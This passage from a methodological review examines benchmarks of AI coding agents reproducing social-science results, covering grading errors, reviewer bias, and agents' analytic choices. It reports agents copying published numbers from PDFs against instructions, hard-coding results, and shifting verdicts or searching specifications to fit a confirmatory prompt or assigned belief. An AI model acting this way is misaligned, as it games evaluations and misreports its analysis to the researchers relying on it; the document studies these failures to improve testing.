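Earlier examples illustrate three of the other causes: Brady and Finnigan's unstated treatment of self-employment (underspecification), the misprinted star in their table (a published mistake), and the mix-ups of dollars and cents in Kohler and colleagues' comparison (a grader fault). As an example of missing data, Xu and Yang list a paper whose authors bought key variables from a commercial provider and left them out of the public package.

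A gap in a paper produces a difference only when an agent fills it wrongly. Kohler and colleagues' agents all worked from the same papers, but the number of differences that traced back to unclear papers varied a lot between agents. The better agents more often did what the authors had done. Removing these differences from an agent's score as "the paper's fault" would therefore be a mistake, because an agent that worked out that the code 200 meant Democrats would have no advantage over one that wrongly settled on 100.

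### Asking a language model for the cause

Kohler and colleagues had a language model sort the differences. For tables that scored worse than a B, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI compared the agent's Python code with the authors' code and described where they diverged. A further check traced each divergence back through the documents:

- If the package lacked the necessary data, the cause was missing data.
- If the paper omitted or contradicted what the authors' code did, the cause was a mismatch between paper and code.
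- If the paper was clear but the extracted description was not, the cause was the extraction.
- If the description was clear but the agent did something else, the cause was the agent.

This procedure linked more than three-quarters of the divergences to a specific cause. The most common was a mismatch between paper and code, which means that the paper's text describes the analysis incompletely or inaccurately, though its findings may still be correct. Agent errors were the second most common cause, but they made up a fairly small share of the total for the strongest agents.

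Individual labels are less reliable than these totals might suggest. In the study of voters' judgments, all seven agents replaced the mediation method with something simpler. The model labelled this an agent error for Claude Code and a mismatch between paper and code for the other six, even though all seven had the same description. Unless Claude Code broke some instruction that the others followed, at least one of the labels is wrong.

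The team then checked by hand 53 divergences from six tables in four short papers. The reviewers, who had co-written the study, confirmed 49 as meaningful. They confirmed the model's label for the cause in only 33 of those 49.

| Cause according to the model | Cases | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer unsure | Reviewer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between paper and code | 29 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
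| Agent error | 13 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Faulty extraction | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 49 | 33 | 10 | 6 |

The reviewers rejected only six labels outright, but eight of the ten uncertain cases were mismatches between paper and code, the category that supports the team's conclusion that papers often describe their methods too loosely. Depending on how those eight turned out, between 7% and 34% of the labels in that category would be wrong. The team chose the four papers deliberately and the sample contained no missing-data cases, so the error rates may differ elsewhere.

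A second reviewer independently checked 27 of the divergences. Both reviewers considered all 27 meaningful. They agreed on the type of divergence in 26 cases but on the cause in only 13, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often.

More careful reviewing might not remove all of this disagreement. In the earlier case of the unnamed F-statistic, one reviewer could fault the paper for not naming the version, and another could fault the agent for not knowing which version is usual. To settle this, they would have to agree on what a paper may leave out because its readers should already know it.

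The labels also depend on which model assigns them. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel 334 divergences, and it attributed 44.6% of them to the agent, compared with 32.6% for GPT-5.4. The two models gave the same broad cause in 63.5% of cases. The team found no clear sign that GPT-5.4 had favoured other GPT models, since switching to Claude raised the share attributed to the agent by similar amounts for GPT models (12.8 points) and other models (10.7 points). Claude Code was the only agent whose share fell with the switch, by about two points.

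GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the smallest shares of agent errors under both models. The labels seem good enough to identify which agents make relatively few mistakes, but not to determine whether agents cause a third of the differences or nearly half.

### Flags in 78% of articles, full reproduction in 94%

The number of differences that remain also depends on where a workflow checks for them. Schwartz and colleagues ran a language-model workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. It reran the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Xu and Yang fully reproduced 94.4% of the political science papers that their workflow could run. The two studies counted different things, though economists may also be less careful than political scientists.

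| | Xu and Yang | Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | Three in political science, 2010 to 2025 | Five in economics, 2000 to 2026 |
| Papers counted | 251 with accessible data and runnable code | 4,452 with a published package |
| Parts checked | Regression tables in the main text | Articles and their appendices |
| Headline count | 237 papers in which every coefficient matched | 3,460 articles with flagged discrepancies |

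Coverage alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose each published number has a 0.2% chance of failing to match, independently of the others. If a paper has 30 coefficients in its main regression tables, the chance that all of them match is 0.998³⁰, or 94%. If a workflow checks 750 numbers in the article and its appendix, that chance falls to 0.998⁷⁵⁰, or 22%. The workflow would flag 78% of articles, even though the error rate per number is the same.

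The 30 and 750 are invented figures chosen to fit the two results, and real errors tend to cluster.

The sizes are plausible, though. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample average 296 numbers in their main tables alone, and online appendices can be longer than the articles.

The definition of a discrepancy matters too. A main coefficient with the wrong sign is a discrepancy, but so is a sample size mistyped in an appendix, a last digit rounded the wrong way, or a bootstrapted standard error that changes with the random seed. If a workflow flags all of these, its count of flagged articles weights them equally. Xu and Yang leave out standard errors, and their rounds of repairs give papers extra chances to pass.

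Some flags may be the workflow's own mistakes. If it mishandled one number in a thousand, it would flag 53% of articles with 750 numbers even if every article were perfect. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code and methods correctly. They describe the project as ongoing, with less complete calculations for appendices than for articles, and they apply what they learn from individual cases to the whole collection. The workflow flagged 3,460 articles, but a person has not necessarily confirmed an error in each one.

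People could estimate how many of the 3,460 flagged articles contain a real error by checking a random sample. If they checked 100 and confirmed an error in 30, the 95% confidence interval would be 21% to 39%, or about 730 to 1,350 articles. They could also record how many of the errors affected a main result.

The workflow's other findings need different amounts of review. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy, and a computer can verify this by running both versions. It also found that removing a single observation or group changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.50 can easily change that much without affecting any conclusion, so someone has to check whether the paper relies on the estimate that changed.

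### Whose score is it after review?

A score still belongs to the agent alone after human review if the reviewers only correct the grading, because the agent produced every answer, including the correct ones that were first marked wrong. When CORE-Bench corrected its grading in late 2025, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.5 rose from 78% to 95%.

Even so, a regraded score is comparable only with scores regraded in the same way. Comparing Claude Code's 95% with the same model's 42% in CORE-Agent would credit Claude Code with the 17 points that came from better grading, unless someone had regraded the CORE-Agent run too. Nadgir and colleagues avoided this problem in their later test by cleaning up the benchmark before running their agents on it.

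Reviewers often do more than correct grades. Xu and Yang's workflow ran 2,012 scripts without human intervention, but people had shaped it beforehand by reviewing each new repair, which had to be a general rule rather than a patch for a single paper. Xu and Yang could not have written all the rules in advance, because about 40% of the kinds of problems they resolved did not appear until the evaluation.

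One of these rules lets the workflow accept a variable name that differs by up to two characters from the one in the code. If the code refers to "serfperc" and the data set has only "serfperc1", the workflow uses "serfperc1". This is useful for typing errors but risky in a data set that contains both "income1" and "income2". A person reviewing the rule has to judge whether later checks would catch a wrong substitution. They probably would in this workflow, because an estimate has to match the published one before the workflow uses it for further tests.

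People also supplied files. In a separate test on 67 studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects, the workflow completed 55 by itself. The packages for the other 12 were no longer online, but Xu and Yang had kept copies from an earlier project. With those copies, the workflow completed all 67.

| What the reviewer does | What the new score measures |
|---|---|
| Corrects the grading | The agent's original work, more accurately |
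| Supplies a missing file | The agent with help finding data |
| Repairs the code or adds a repair rule | An improved system, which needs testing on new papers |
| Removes a faulty task | The agent's work on a different set of tasks |

Reviewing only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, so it introduces a bias even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 results right. The grader wrongly fails 10 of the 80 correct results and wrongly passes 5 of the 20 incorrect ones, so the reported score is 75. Reviewers who check the 25 failures find the 10 correct results among them and raise the score to 85. To reach the true score of 80, they would also have to check the passes and find the 5 incorrect results.

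The size of this bias depends on how easily a wrong result can pass. Xu and Yang had people review failures, but their exact-match rule makes it unlikely that a whole paper passes wrongly. The bias could be much larger with a lenient match rule or a model judge. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, found that a second model judge passed twice as many submissions as the first. If people reviewed only the failures, twice as many passes would go unchecked under the second judge.

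That study also tested an automatic checker meant to trace each number in a paper to the experiment that produced it. The checker certified 23% of the claims, with a precision of over 90%. Most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable, so *Beyond fabrication* recommends sending them to people instead of counting them as failures. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but up to a tenth of the certifications could still be wrong, and reviewers would find those errors only if they also checked some of the certified claims.

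### How much reviewers miss

The calculations above assume that reviewers are always right. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well researchers check published studies with and without AI. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social-science paper, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The organizers had already reproduced these results. Each event used two papers with coding errors that the organizers knew about but had not made public.

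Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at its code and data. They had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance, but they could run the code it gave them on their own computers.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
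| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37% figure is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, without a scaffold that could search folders and rerun R or Stata code on its own. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call the result a lower bound, and the agents described earlier rerun most replication packages without help.

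The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more relevant to review. Both groups reproduced nearly all the results, but the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the claims under test). After adjustment for team size, skill and other factors, the difference was about one major error per team (p = 0.006). Of the seven main outcomes, only this one differed significantly between the groups. Multiplying the p-value by seven, a strict correction for testing several outcomes, gives 0.042, so chance is still not a very likely explanation.

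It is unclear why the assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT to notice problems and read the code less closely themselves. But the teams that used ChatGPT least found, if anything, fewer errors than those that used it most, although the samples were too small for a firm conclusion. The teams also had little incentive to search hard, since every participant became a coauthor regardless of performance.

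On average, teams missed 85% of the errors that the organizers knew about. That average and the estimated differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed about 78%, assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. Seven hours is a short time to learn an unfamiliar study and audit its code, so reviewers with more time would probably do better. But someone reviewing hundreds of benchmark results is unlikely to spend a day on each.

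Newer models could change these results in either direction, because a better assistant finds more errors itself but also gives people more reason to trust its work without checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the specific evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Participants' impressions were also unreliable in the 2024 trial. In later focus groups, members of assisted teams said AI had sped up their work, but these teams had not reproduced the results any faster than human-only teams.

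Reviewers are more likely to miss errors among passes than among failures, because a failure comes with two numbers that disagree, which shows the reviewer where to look, while a wrongly passed result has no such clue. In the example with 100 results, if reviewers check everything and recognize all 10 wrongly failed results but only one of the five wrongly passed ones, they would report a score of 84. The true score is 80, and they would have reported 85 without checking the passes at all.

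Benchmark developers can measure how much their reviewers miss by planting errors, much as the trial used papers with known errors. Suppose they add 20 wrong results to the passes, and the reviewers find 6 of them, along with 3 wrong results that nobody planted. The reviewers found 30% of the planted errors, which suggests that there were about 10 unplanted errors, of which about 7 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Reviewers should also see passes and failures in random order, without the grader's verdict, so that they examine both equally closely.

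## High scores that do not come from the analysis

A reviewer who compares an agent's table with the published one will pass a coefficient of −2.4 however the agent got it. The agent could copy the number if the newspaper paper is in its folder, or recall it if the paper was in the model's training data, and neither requires any analysis. It could also run regressions with one specification after another and report the one that gives −2.4, but then it is choosing the specification to match the published number.

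Strict match rules do nothing against copying, because a copied number matches exactly. They give some protection against recall, since a model is more likely to recall that a paper found lower turnout than to recall the exact estimate of −2.4 in column 2. Under a rule that compares only signs, recalling the direction of the effect would be enough to score a match.

Strict rules also make a search harder, mainly when one specification must match several numbers. Suppose the 48 specifications of the newspaper study give estimates scattered at random between −3.6 and −1.2, all within 1.96 standard errors of −2.4. The chance that at least one rounds to exactly −2.4 is 1 − (23/24)⁴⁸, or about 87%. If the same specification must also match a second, unrelated coefficient that is equally hard to match, the chance falls to about 8%.

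An agent can copy or look up the published result in any benchmark that supplies the paper, as REPRO-Bench does, or lets the agent find it online. It can also recall the result if the paper was published before the model's training cutoff. These shortcuts are less of a problem in tests on new data, because the published result is no longer the answer.

### Copying the published numbers

Kohler and colleagues blanked their tables because early agents had often copied visible results, but the original packages and PDFs were still on the same computer, outside the agent's folder. The team told the agents not to leave the folder or look for the paper, and switched off web access as far as each scaffold allowed. After the runs, they used a program to extract every file path and web address from the logs and mark the forbidden ones. They also used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to check the logs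 for violations. It flagged too many, so the team inspected the serious cases by hand and reran any in which information had leaked.

GPT-5.4-mini also searched the agents' scripts for hard-coded results, numbers that an agent types into a script instead of calculating them from the data. It would flag a line such as "coefficient = -2.4" whether the agent had copied, recalled or invented the number. Of the runs that received a clear rating, 293 were clean and 42 were not. The clean runs averaged 3.03 on the five-point grade scale and the others 2.55, so hard-coding doesn't seem to have inflated the scores overall. The others may have scored lower because agents type in numbers when their analysis has already failed.

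Rerunning an agent's code, as the evaluator in *PAPERBENCHX* does, would not catch a hard-coded number, because the script would print the same number again. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, lists failures that replication benchmarks still do not resolve, including metrics that agents invent or copy from the paper they are replicating.

*ReplicationBench*, an astrophysics benchmark, normally hides any numbers in a paper that would give away the answers. When Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) left these numbers visible, some agents also scored at least 15% to 20% above their usual level by copying them, against their instructions and often after several failed attempts at the task.

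### When the right answer is "No Data"

SocSci-Repro-Bench normally withholds the original paper from the agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, by the benchmark's developers, repeated the test with the original paper's PDF added to each package. Accuracy across all 221 tasks rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex.

The results were different on the ten tasks whose right answer is "No Data". One of these comes from a study of cheating on survey questions, with one German and one American sample. The package contains only the German sample. An agent asked for the share of Americans who cheated should therefore answer "No Data", but if it has the PDF, it can look up the figure. Both agents got all ten tasks right without the PDF, but with it Claude Code got 63.3% right and Codex 90.0%. The developers report that the agents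 tended to take the expected number from the paper.

Each agent attempted ten tasks three times. Claude Code got 11 of its 30 answers wrong, and Codex got three of its 30 wrong. The answers are not independent, since an agent may well make the same mistake every time it attempts a task. Ten tasks are enough to show that copying happens, but too few to estimate how often or to conclude that Codex copies less often.

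These ten are also the only tasks on which copying can lower an agent's score. The developers chose the other 211 because the authors' code reproduces the published result, so a copied answer is always right. On those tasks, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96% when it had the paper's PDF. The paper may have helped it find the right model or table, or it may have copied more answers, and we can't tell which from the scores.

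Agents don't always copy published results when they can. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, a data set and the full paper for each of 180 studies, and told it to calculate the result from the data without reusing the paper's statistics. They converted its results to Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. The model came within 0.05 of the published effect in only 24% of the studies for which it produced an estimate, and in 22% when it had just the abstract instead of the full paper. An agent that copied would have matched far more often with the full paper, and its match rate would have fallen much more with just the abstract.

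### Remembering the paper

If an agent's score came from memory, it should do worse on papers published after its model's training cutoff, the date when the model's main training text ends. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before the cutoff with five from after it, all from the *Economic Journal*. Claude Code and Codex both did slightly better on the newer papers, but neither difference was statistically significant. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for older papers and 96.2% for newer ones. Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%.

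These comparisons could miss a modest effect of memory. Only eight of the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench appeared after April 2025, the cutoff its developers give for Claude Code. At the average number of tasks per paper, those eight papers account for about 33 tasks. Even if the tasks were independent, the standard error on Claude Code's accuracy for the newer papers would be about four percentage points, so a five-point advantage on older papers could easily go unnoticed. Newer papers may also have tidier packages, which would hide an effect of memory.

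The training cutoff dates are uncertain. The SocSci-Repro-Bench paper lists May 2024 for Codex's model, while Kohler and colleagues list August 2025 for both that model and Claude Code's. Of the 23 benchmark papers published after May 2024, only six appeared after August 2025. If the later date is right, Codex's model could have seen the other 17, which the comparison treats as new to it.

Developers also continue to train a model after the main stage, using selected examples and tasks that reward correct answers. This material can be newer than the model's cutoff. If it included replication packages or benchmark tasks, the model's training could have covered a paper published after the cutoff. Kohler and colleagues point out that their comparison cannot rule this out.

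*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* also describes a test of whether agents recognized the papers. After three research assistants removed identifying details from the packages, the agents had to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code gave the exact title for 10 of the 54 papers, the correct authors for 11, and all four details for six. Codex answered "unknown" for 92.6% of the authors, journals and years, and did not fully identify any paper.

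Recognition on this scale could explain only a small part of Claude Code's score. Even if it recited every answer for the 11 papers whose authors it named, its accuracy on the other 43 would be about 92%, assuming those 11 papers had the average number of tasks.

However, a model can benefit from having seen a paper even if it cannot name it. Holtdirk and colleagues note that this exposure could help a model write suitable code even if it cannot recall the reported effect. For the newspaper study, it might have learned that researchers usually count a switch to weekly publication as a closure. A check for hard-coded numbers would not detect this, because the script would calculate everything from the data.

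SocSci-Repro-Bench removed the titles and authors' names from the packages for CORE-Bench's social-science papers, and both agents' scores fell by more than the recognition test would suggest. The paper suggests that the agents had been using these details to retrieve or infer answers. But Codex also failed to produce any answer for 16.7% of the tasks, up from none, so editing the packages may have made some of them harder to run. An agent that had been answering from memory might also fail to answer without the title, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

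Testers can measure recall more directly by asking for the answer without letting the agent calculate it. When Ye and colleagues took away the tools for running code and made models guess, the models got between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers right. OpenAI's o3 got about 8%, half its normal score of 16%. Not all of this is recall, since an astronomer could also guess some of the values. With the tools, o3 might also have calculated some of the answers it could guess.

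Another way to check whether a model is reciting a known result is to change the right answer. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) does this with the LaLonde data, a well-known data set on job training and earnings in which the accepted effect is $1,794. The researchers disguised the data, drew new samples from it and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The model's estimates rose by about 80 cents for every dollar added to the true effect, and almost never came very close to $1,794. If the model had been reciting the published figure, its estimates would have stayed near $1,794 whatever the shift. The model was therefore analyzing the data, but only the version of the agent with the most support was reasonably accurate.

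### Searching for the published number

People who rebuild an analysis often use the published results as a guide, for example by revising their sample until it has the published 398 towns instead of 401. This can also hide mistakes. If an agent codes some closures wrongly and gets −1.9 instead of the published −2.4, it might then drop the control for income and happen to get −2.4. The benchmark would record a match because the two errors cancel out.

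SocSci-Repro-Bench tried to provoke this kind of search. It gave the agents the packages and PDFs with a new prompt, written as if by the project's lead researcher. The prompt presented the exercise as a way to report uncertainty transparently, and told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". The table compares all three conditions.

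| | Package only | Package and PDF | Package, PDF and new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, ten "No Data" tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, ten "No Data" tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Codex, tasks left unanswered | 17.8% | 12.2% | 0.5% |

The agents had the PDF in both of the last two conditions, so the difference between those columns shows the effect of the prompt. Claude Code's fall on the "No Data" tasks came from the PDF alone, and the prompt did not make it worse. Codex went from 27 right answers out of 30 to 18, so the prompt seems to have affected it, although the sample is again only ten tasks.

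Codex's overall accuracy rose because it stopped leaving tasks unanswered. The developers suggest that the prompt made it work through errors instead of giving up. That is plausible, but copying more answers from the PDF would also have raised its score.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents search for an analysis that matches the published result. On the "No Data" tasks, the agents filled the gaps by copying numbers from the PDF. The developers illustrate the danger of searching with an example in which the code gives an effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08) but the paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). An honest agent would report the difference, while one under pressure to match might change the controls or the sample until it got 0.18. None of the benchmark's tasks contain such a discrepancy, because the developers kept only results that the code reproduces. Testing for this behavior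 would require packages whose code runs but gives different results from the paper.

Milder prompt wording seems to matter less. Holtdirk and colleagues told their model to act either as a supportive reviewer who expects the claim to hold or as a sceptical one. The share of studies within 0.05 of the published effect differed by only four percentage points between the two prompts. Neither prompt told the model to choose among several analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues found that explicit instructions to do so had a much larger effect on Claude Code's conclusions in open analysis.

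### Safeguards and realism

Hiding the results is the most effective protection against copying and searching, because an agent can't aim for a number it hasn't seen. But it also makes the task less like real replication. Replicators normally have the full paper, as did the human reanalysts in Holtdirk and colleagues' comparison with their model. Testers could make the task somewhat more realistic by showing the sample sizes and hiding only the estimates. An agent could then discover that its sample had three towns too many without learning that the estimate was −2.4.

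Removing titles and authors makes recall less likely, but it can also remove context that helps an agent interpret the data. Removing them thoroughly is also hard. When Claude Code scanned the packages for SocSci-Repro-Bench after the research assistants had cleaned them, it still found authors' names in folder paths and links to personal repositories.

Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents it from looking up the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of deep research agents' high benchmark scores to answers that leaked through the web, and recommends testing them on a fixed, isolated collection of sources. But an offline agent can't search for data, which is part of replicating a study on new data. Nguyen and colleagues compromise by allowing internet access only while the agent gathers information.

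Checking logs and scripts afterwards doesn't change the task, though people have to review whatever gets flagged. Adding more tasks with missing data would reduce realism only slightly, since real packages often lack files. It would also reveal copying even when the agent has the paper.

Testers could also alter the data, as in the LaLonde test. They might delete 80 towns at random from the newspaper study and rerun the political scientist's code to get a new correct answer, say −1.7. An agent that still returned −2.4 would probably have copied or recalled it. The two numbers are less than one standard error apart, so the match rule would have to be strict enough to distinguish them. A careful agent should also report that the paper describes 398 towns while the file supports an analysis of only 318.

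## Choices that have no published answer to match

When a benchmark scores agents against −2.4, they don't have to decide whether newspaper closures are worth studying, whether to use turnout as the outcome, or whether comparing towns with and without closures is a good way to study them. They also don't have to weigh mixed evidence, because they can reproduce every estimate without saying whether closures reduce turnout. When a task includes these decisions, no published number can serve as the right answer, so testers have to compare agents with people who faced the same choices or ask people to judge the agents' work.

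### Seventy-three teams with the same data

In a many-analysts study, researchers independently test the same hypothesis on the same data, and the organizers compare the results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran one with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams tested the hypothesis that Brady and Finnigan had examined, that more immigration reduces public support for social policies, again using data from the International Social Survey Programme. Most of the researchers had relevant experience; for example, 83% had taught data analysis.

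The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. Each team had to decide whether to measure immigration as a stock (immigrants living in a country) or a flow (immigrants arriving), which countries and survey years to include, and whether to analyze six policy areas separately or combine them. But the choices that Breznau and colleagues recorded explained very little of the variation in the estimates.

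Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, since immigrant stock and pensions are a different subject from immigrant flow and housing. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, which agrees with Brady and Finnigan's finding of no general effect. Much of the variation was between specifications from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

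The vague hypothesis is an advantage when testing agents, because deciding what a hypothesis means is part of research. An agent whose estimates fall within the range of the human results has done roughly what researchers do, but it may still be wrong, because the human results are not known to be correct.

### Forty attempts by agents

Agents make many-analysts studies cheap. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about financial markets in about 25 hours, for $1,558 in total.

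Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, the same agents that tried to rebuild Brady and Finnigan's tables. Each agent made 20 attempts without human help or memory of earlier attempts. In each attempt, it wrote a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then carried out the plan and chose one of three verdicts on the hypothesis: support, lack of support, or not testable.

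The table compares the agents with 20 randomly chosen human teams, except in the last row, which covers 72 teams. Similarity is the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number that either makes, so identical specifications score 1.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Fewest and most estimates | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |
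| Estimates not significantly different from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median similarity of two specifications in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Verdict of support | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code ran about three times as many specifications as Codex or the human teams, and its specifications were about as varied as the human ones. Codex's specifications resembled each other much more than the human ones did, so Alizadeh and colleagues' description of Codex as matching human diversity fits the number of its specifications better than their content.

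Both agents also controlled for national income per person in every specification, compared with 8% of the human specifications. Neither agent ever made 32 of the choices that appear in the human specifications, such as including any of six Eastern European countries in the sample. This may be partly because the instructions told the agents to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies.

These comparisons depend on a fixed list of 174 choices, and such lists can miss important ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study by Bertran and colleagues in which about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from AI analyses did not fit the researchers' categories. In one example, an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

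The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the full distributions of estimates for the six policy areas and a combined scale. Codex's estimates differed significantly from the human teams' on two of these seven outcomes, including the combined scale. Claude Code's differed significantly on three, also including the combined scale, and were more tightly bunched than the human estimates on those three.

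However, the agents' instructions included an earlier study's finding of no general effect and a request to test whether it was robust. The comparison is fair because the human teams also knew this finding, having first replicated that study. But an agent biased towards the finding would also have ended up close to the human teams.

### From the same estimates to a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that variety is useful in the design layer, where an analyst chooses how to produce the estimates, because many specifications show how much a result depends on any one of them. They argue that an analyst needs discipline in the verdict layer, where the estimates are turned into a claim, because without a rule for reading them, a large and varied set becomes "a menu of conclusions to choose from". People also find this step difficult. In Breznau and colleagues' study, the share of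 a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

To test the verdict layer, Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent another 20 times with a confirmatory prompt that told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed much less. The average share that were significantly negative rose from about 19% to 26%, a difference within the variation between runs.

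The estimates were similar in the two sets of analyses, but Claude Code concluded in one set that the data do not support the hypothesis and in the other that they do. A test that compared only the estimates would not have shown this difference. The conclusion could change without a large change in the estimates because the average neutral run already contained about ten significantly negative estimates that an agent could have selected.

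Claude Code did what the prompt asked, so the result reflects its compliance more than its ability to weigh evidence. That compliance is still a problem if a researcher asks for the answer they want.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code leaving decision rules out of its plans. An explicit rule for the verdict appeared in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt and 8 under the confirmatory prompt. But their counts imply that verdicts also changed in the runs that had a rule.

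| Claude Code's verdicts of support | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a rule in the plan | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Runs without a rule in the plan | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Only three more plans lacked a rule under the confirmatory prompt than under the neutral one, too few to explain the 16 additional verdicts of support. The conclusions changed more. Ten of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the neutral prompt, but only two did under the confirmatory one. In one confirmatory run, Claude Code's main specification called for a test on the combined scale. That test was not significant, so Claude Code instead counted how many separate estimates were negative. A rule in the plan therefore offers little protection unless a person or program checks that the conclusion follows it.

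The evidence comes from one research question and two agents, only one of which changed its verdicts much. Nobody gave the human teams a confirmatory prompt, so we don't know whether they would have resisted it better than the agents did.

### When an assigned belief changes the result

In a third set of runs, the prompt described the agents as social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws, but it did not instruct them to select results. This did not detectably change either agent's average estimate. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Claude Code seemed to include more countries and Codex seemed to add more terms to its regressions, but these design changes did not shift the estimates in a consistent direction.

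Human researchers' beliefs seem to matter more. In Breznau and colleagues' study, the teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked the same immigration question and found that beliefs did affect agents' results. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a pro- or anti-immigration belief and told it to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, seeing the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The two sides' average reported estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

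The full record of the runs shows that the two sides' results were almost identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose their final specifications. Pro-immigration agents used immigrant flows more often, which tended to give positive estimates, while anti-immigration agents favoured stocks, which tended to give negative ones. When simple regressions gave negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent took them as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent attributed similar estimates to differences between countries and added controls.

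Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration belief with no assigned belief, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap. The two studies also used different models. The most interesting difference is that Alizadeh and colleagues' agents planned their analysis before seeing any results and reported many estimates, while Miao and colleagues' agents searched through results and reported one. Since the gap was nearly absent in the first round, seeing the results probably matters. An experiment that changed only the order of planning and analysis could test this.

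### Judging a result by the alternatives

Someone reading only the final reports could not have detected this search. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reported analyses. At least two of three human reviewers agreed that there was none in 78% of a sample of 40. Each analysis could be defensible by itself, even though the agent had picked it from 100. A complete search cost about $1.68.

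Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They have agents with different beliefs generate thousands of specifications, remove those that fail review, and calculate an *m*-value:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

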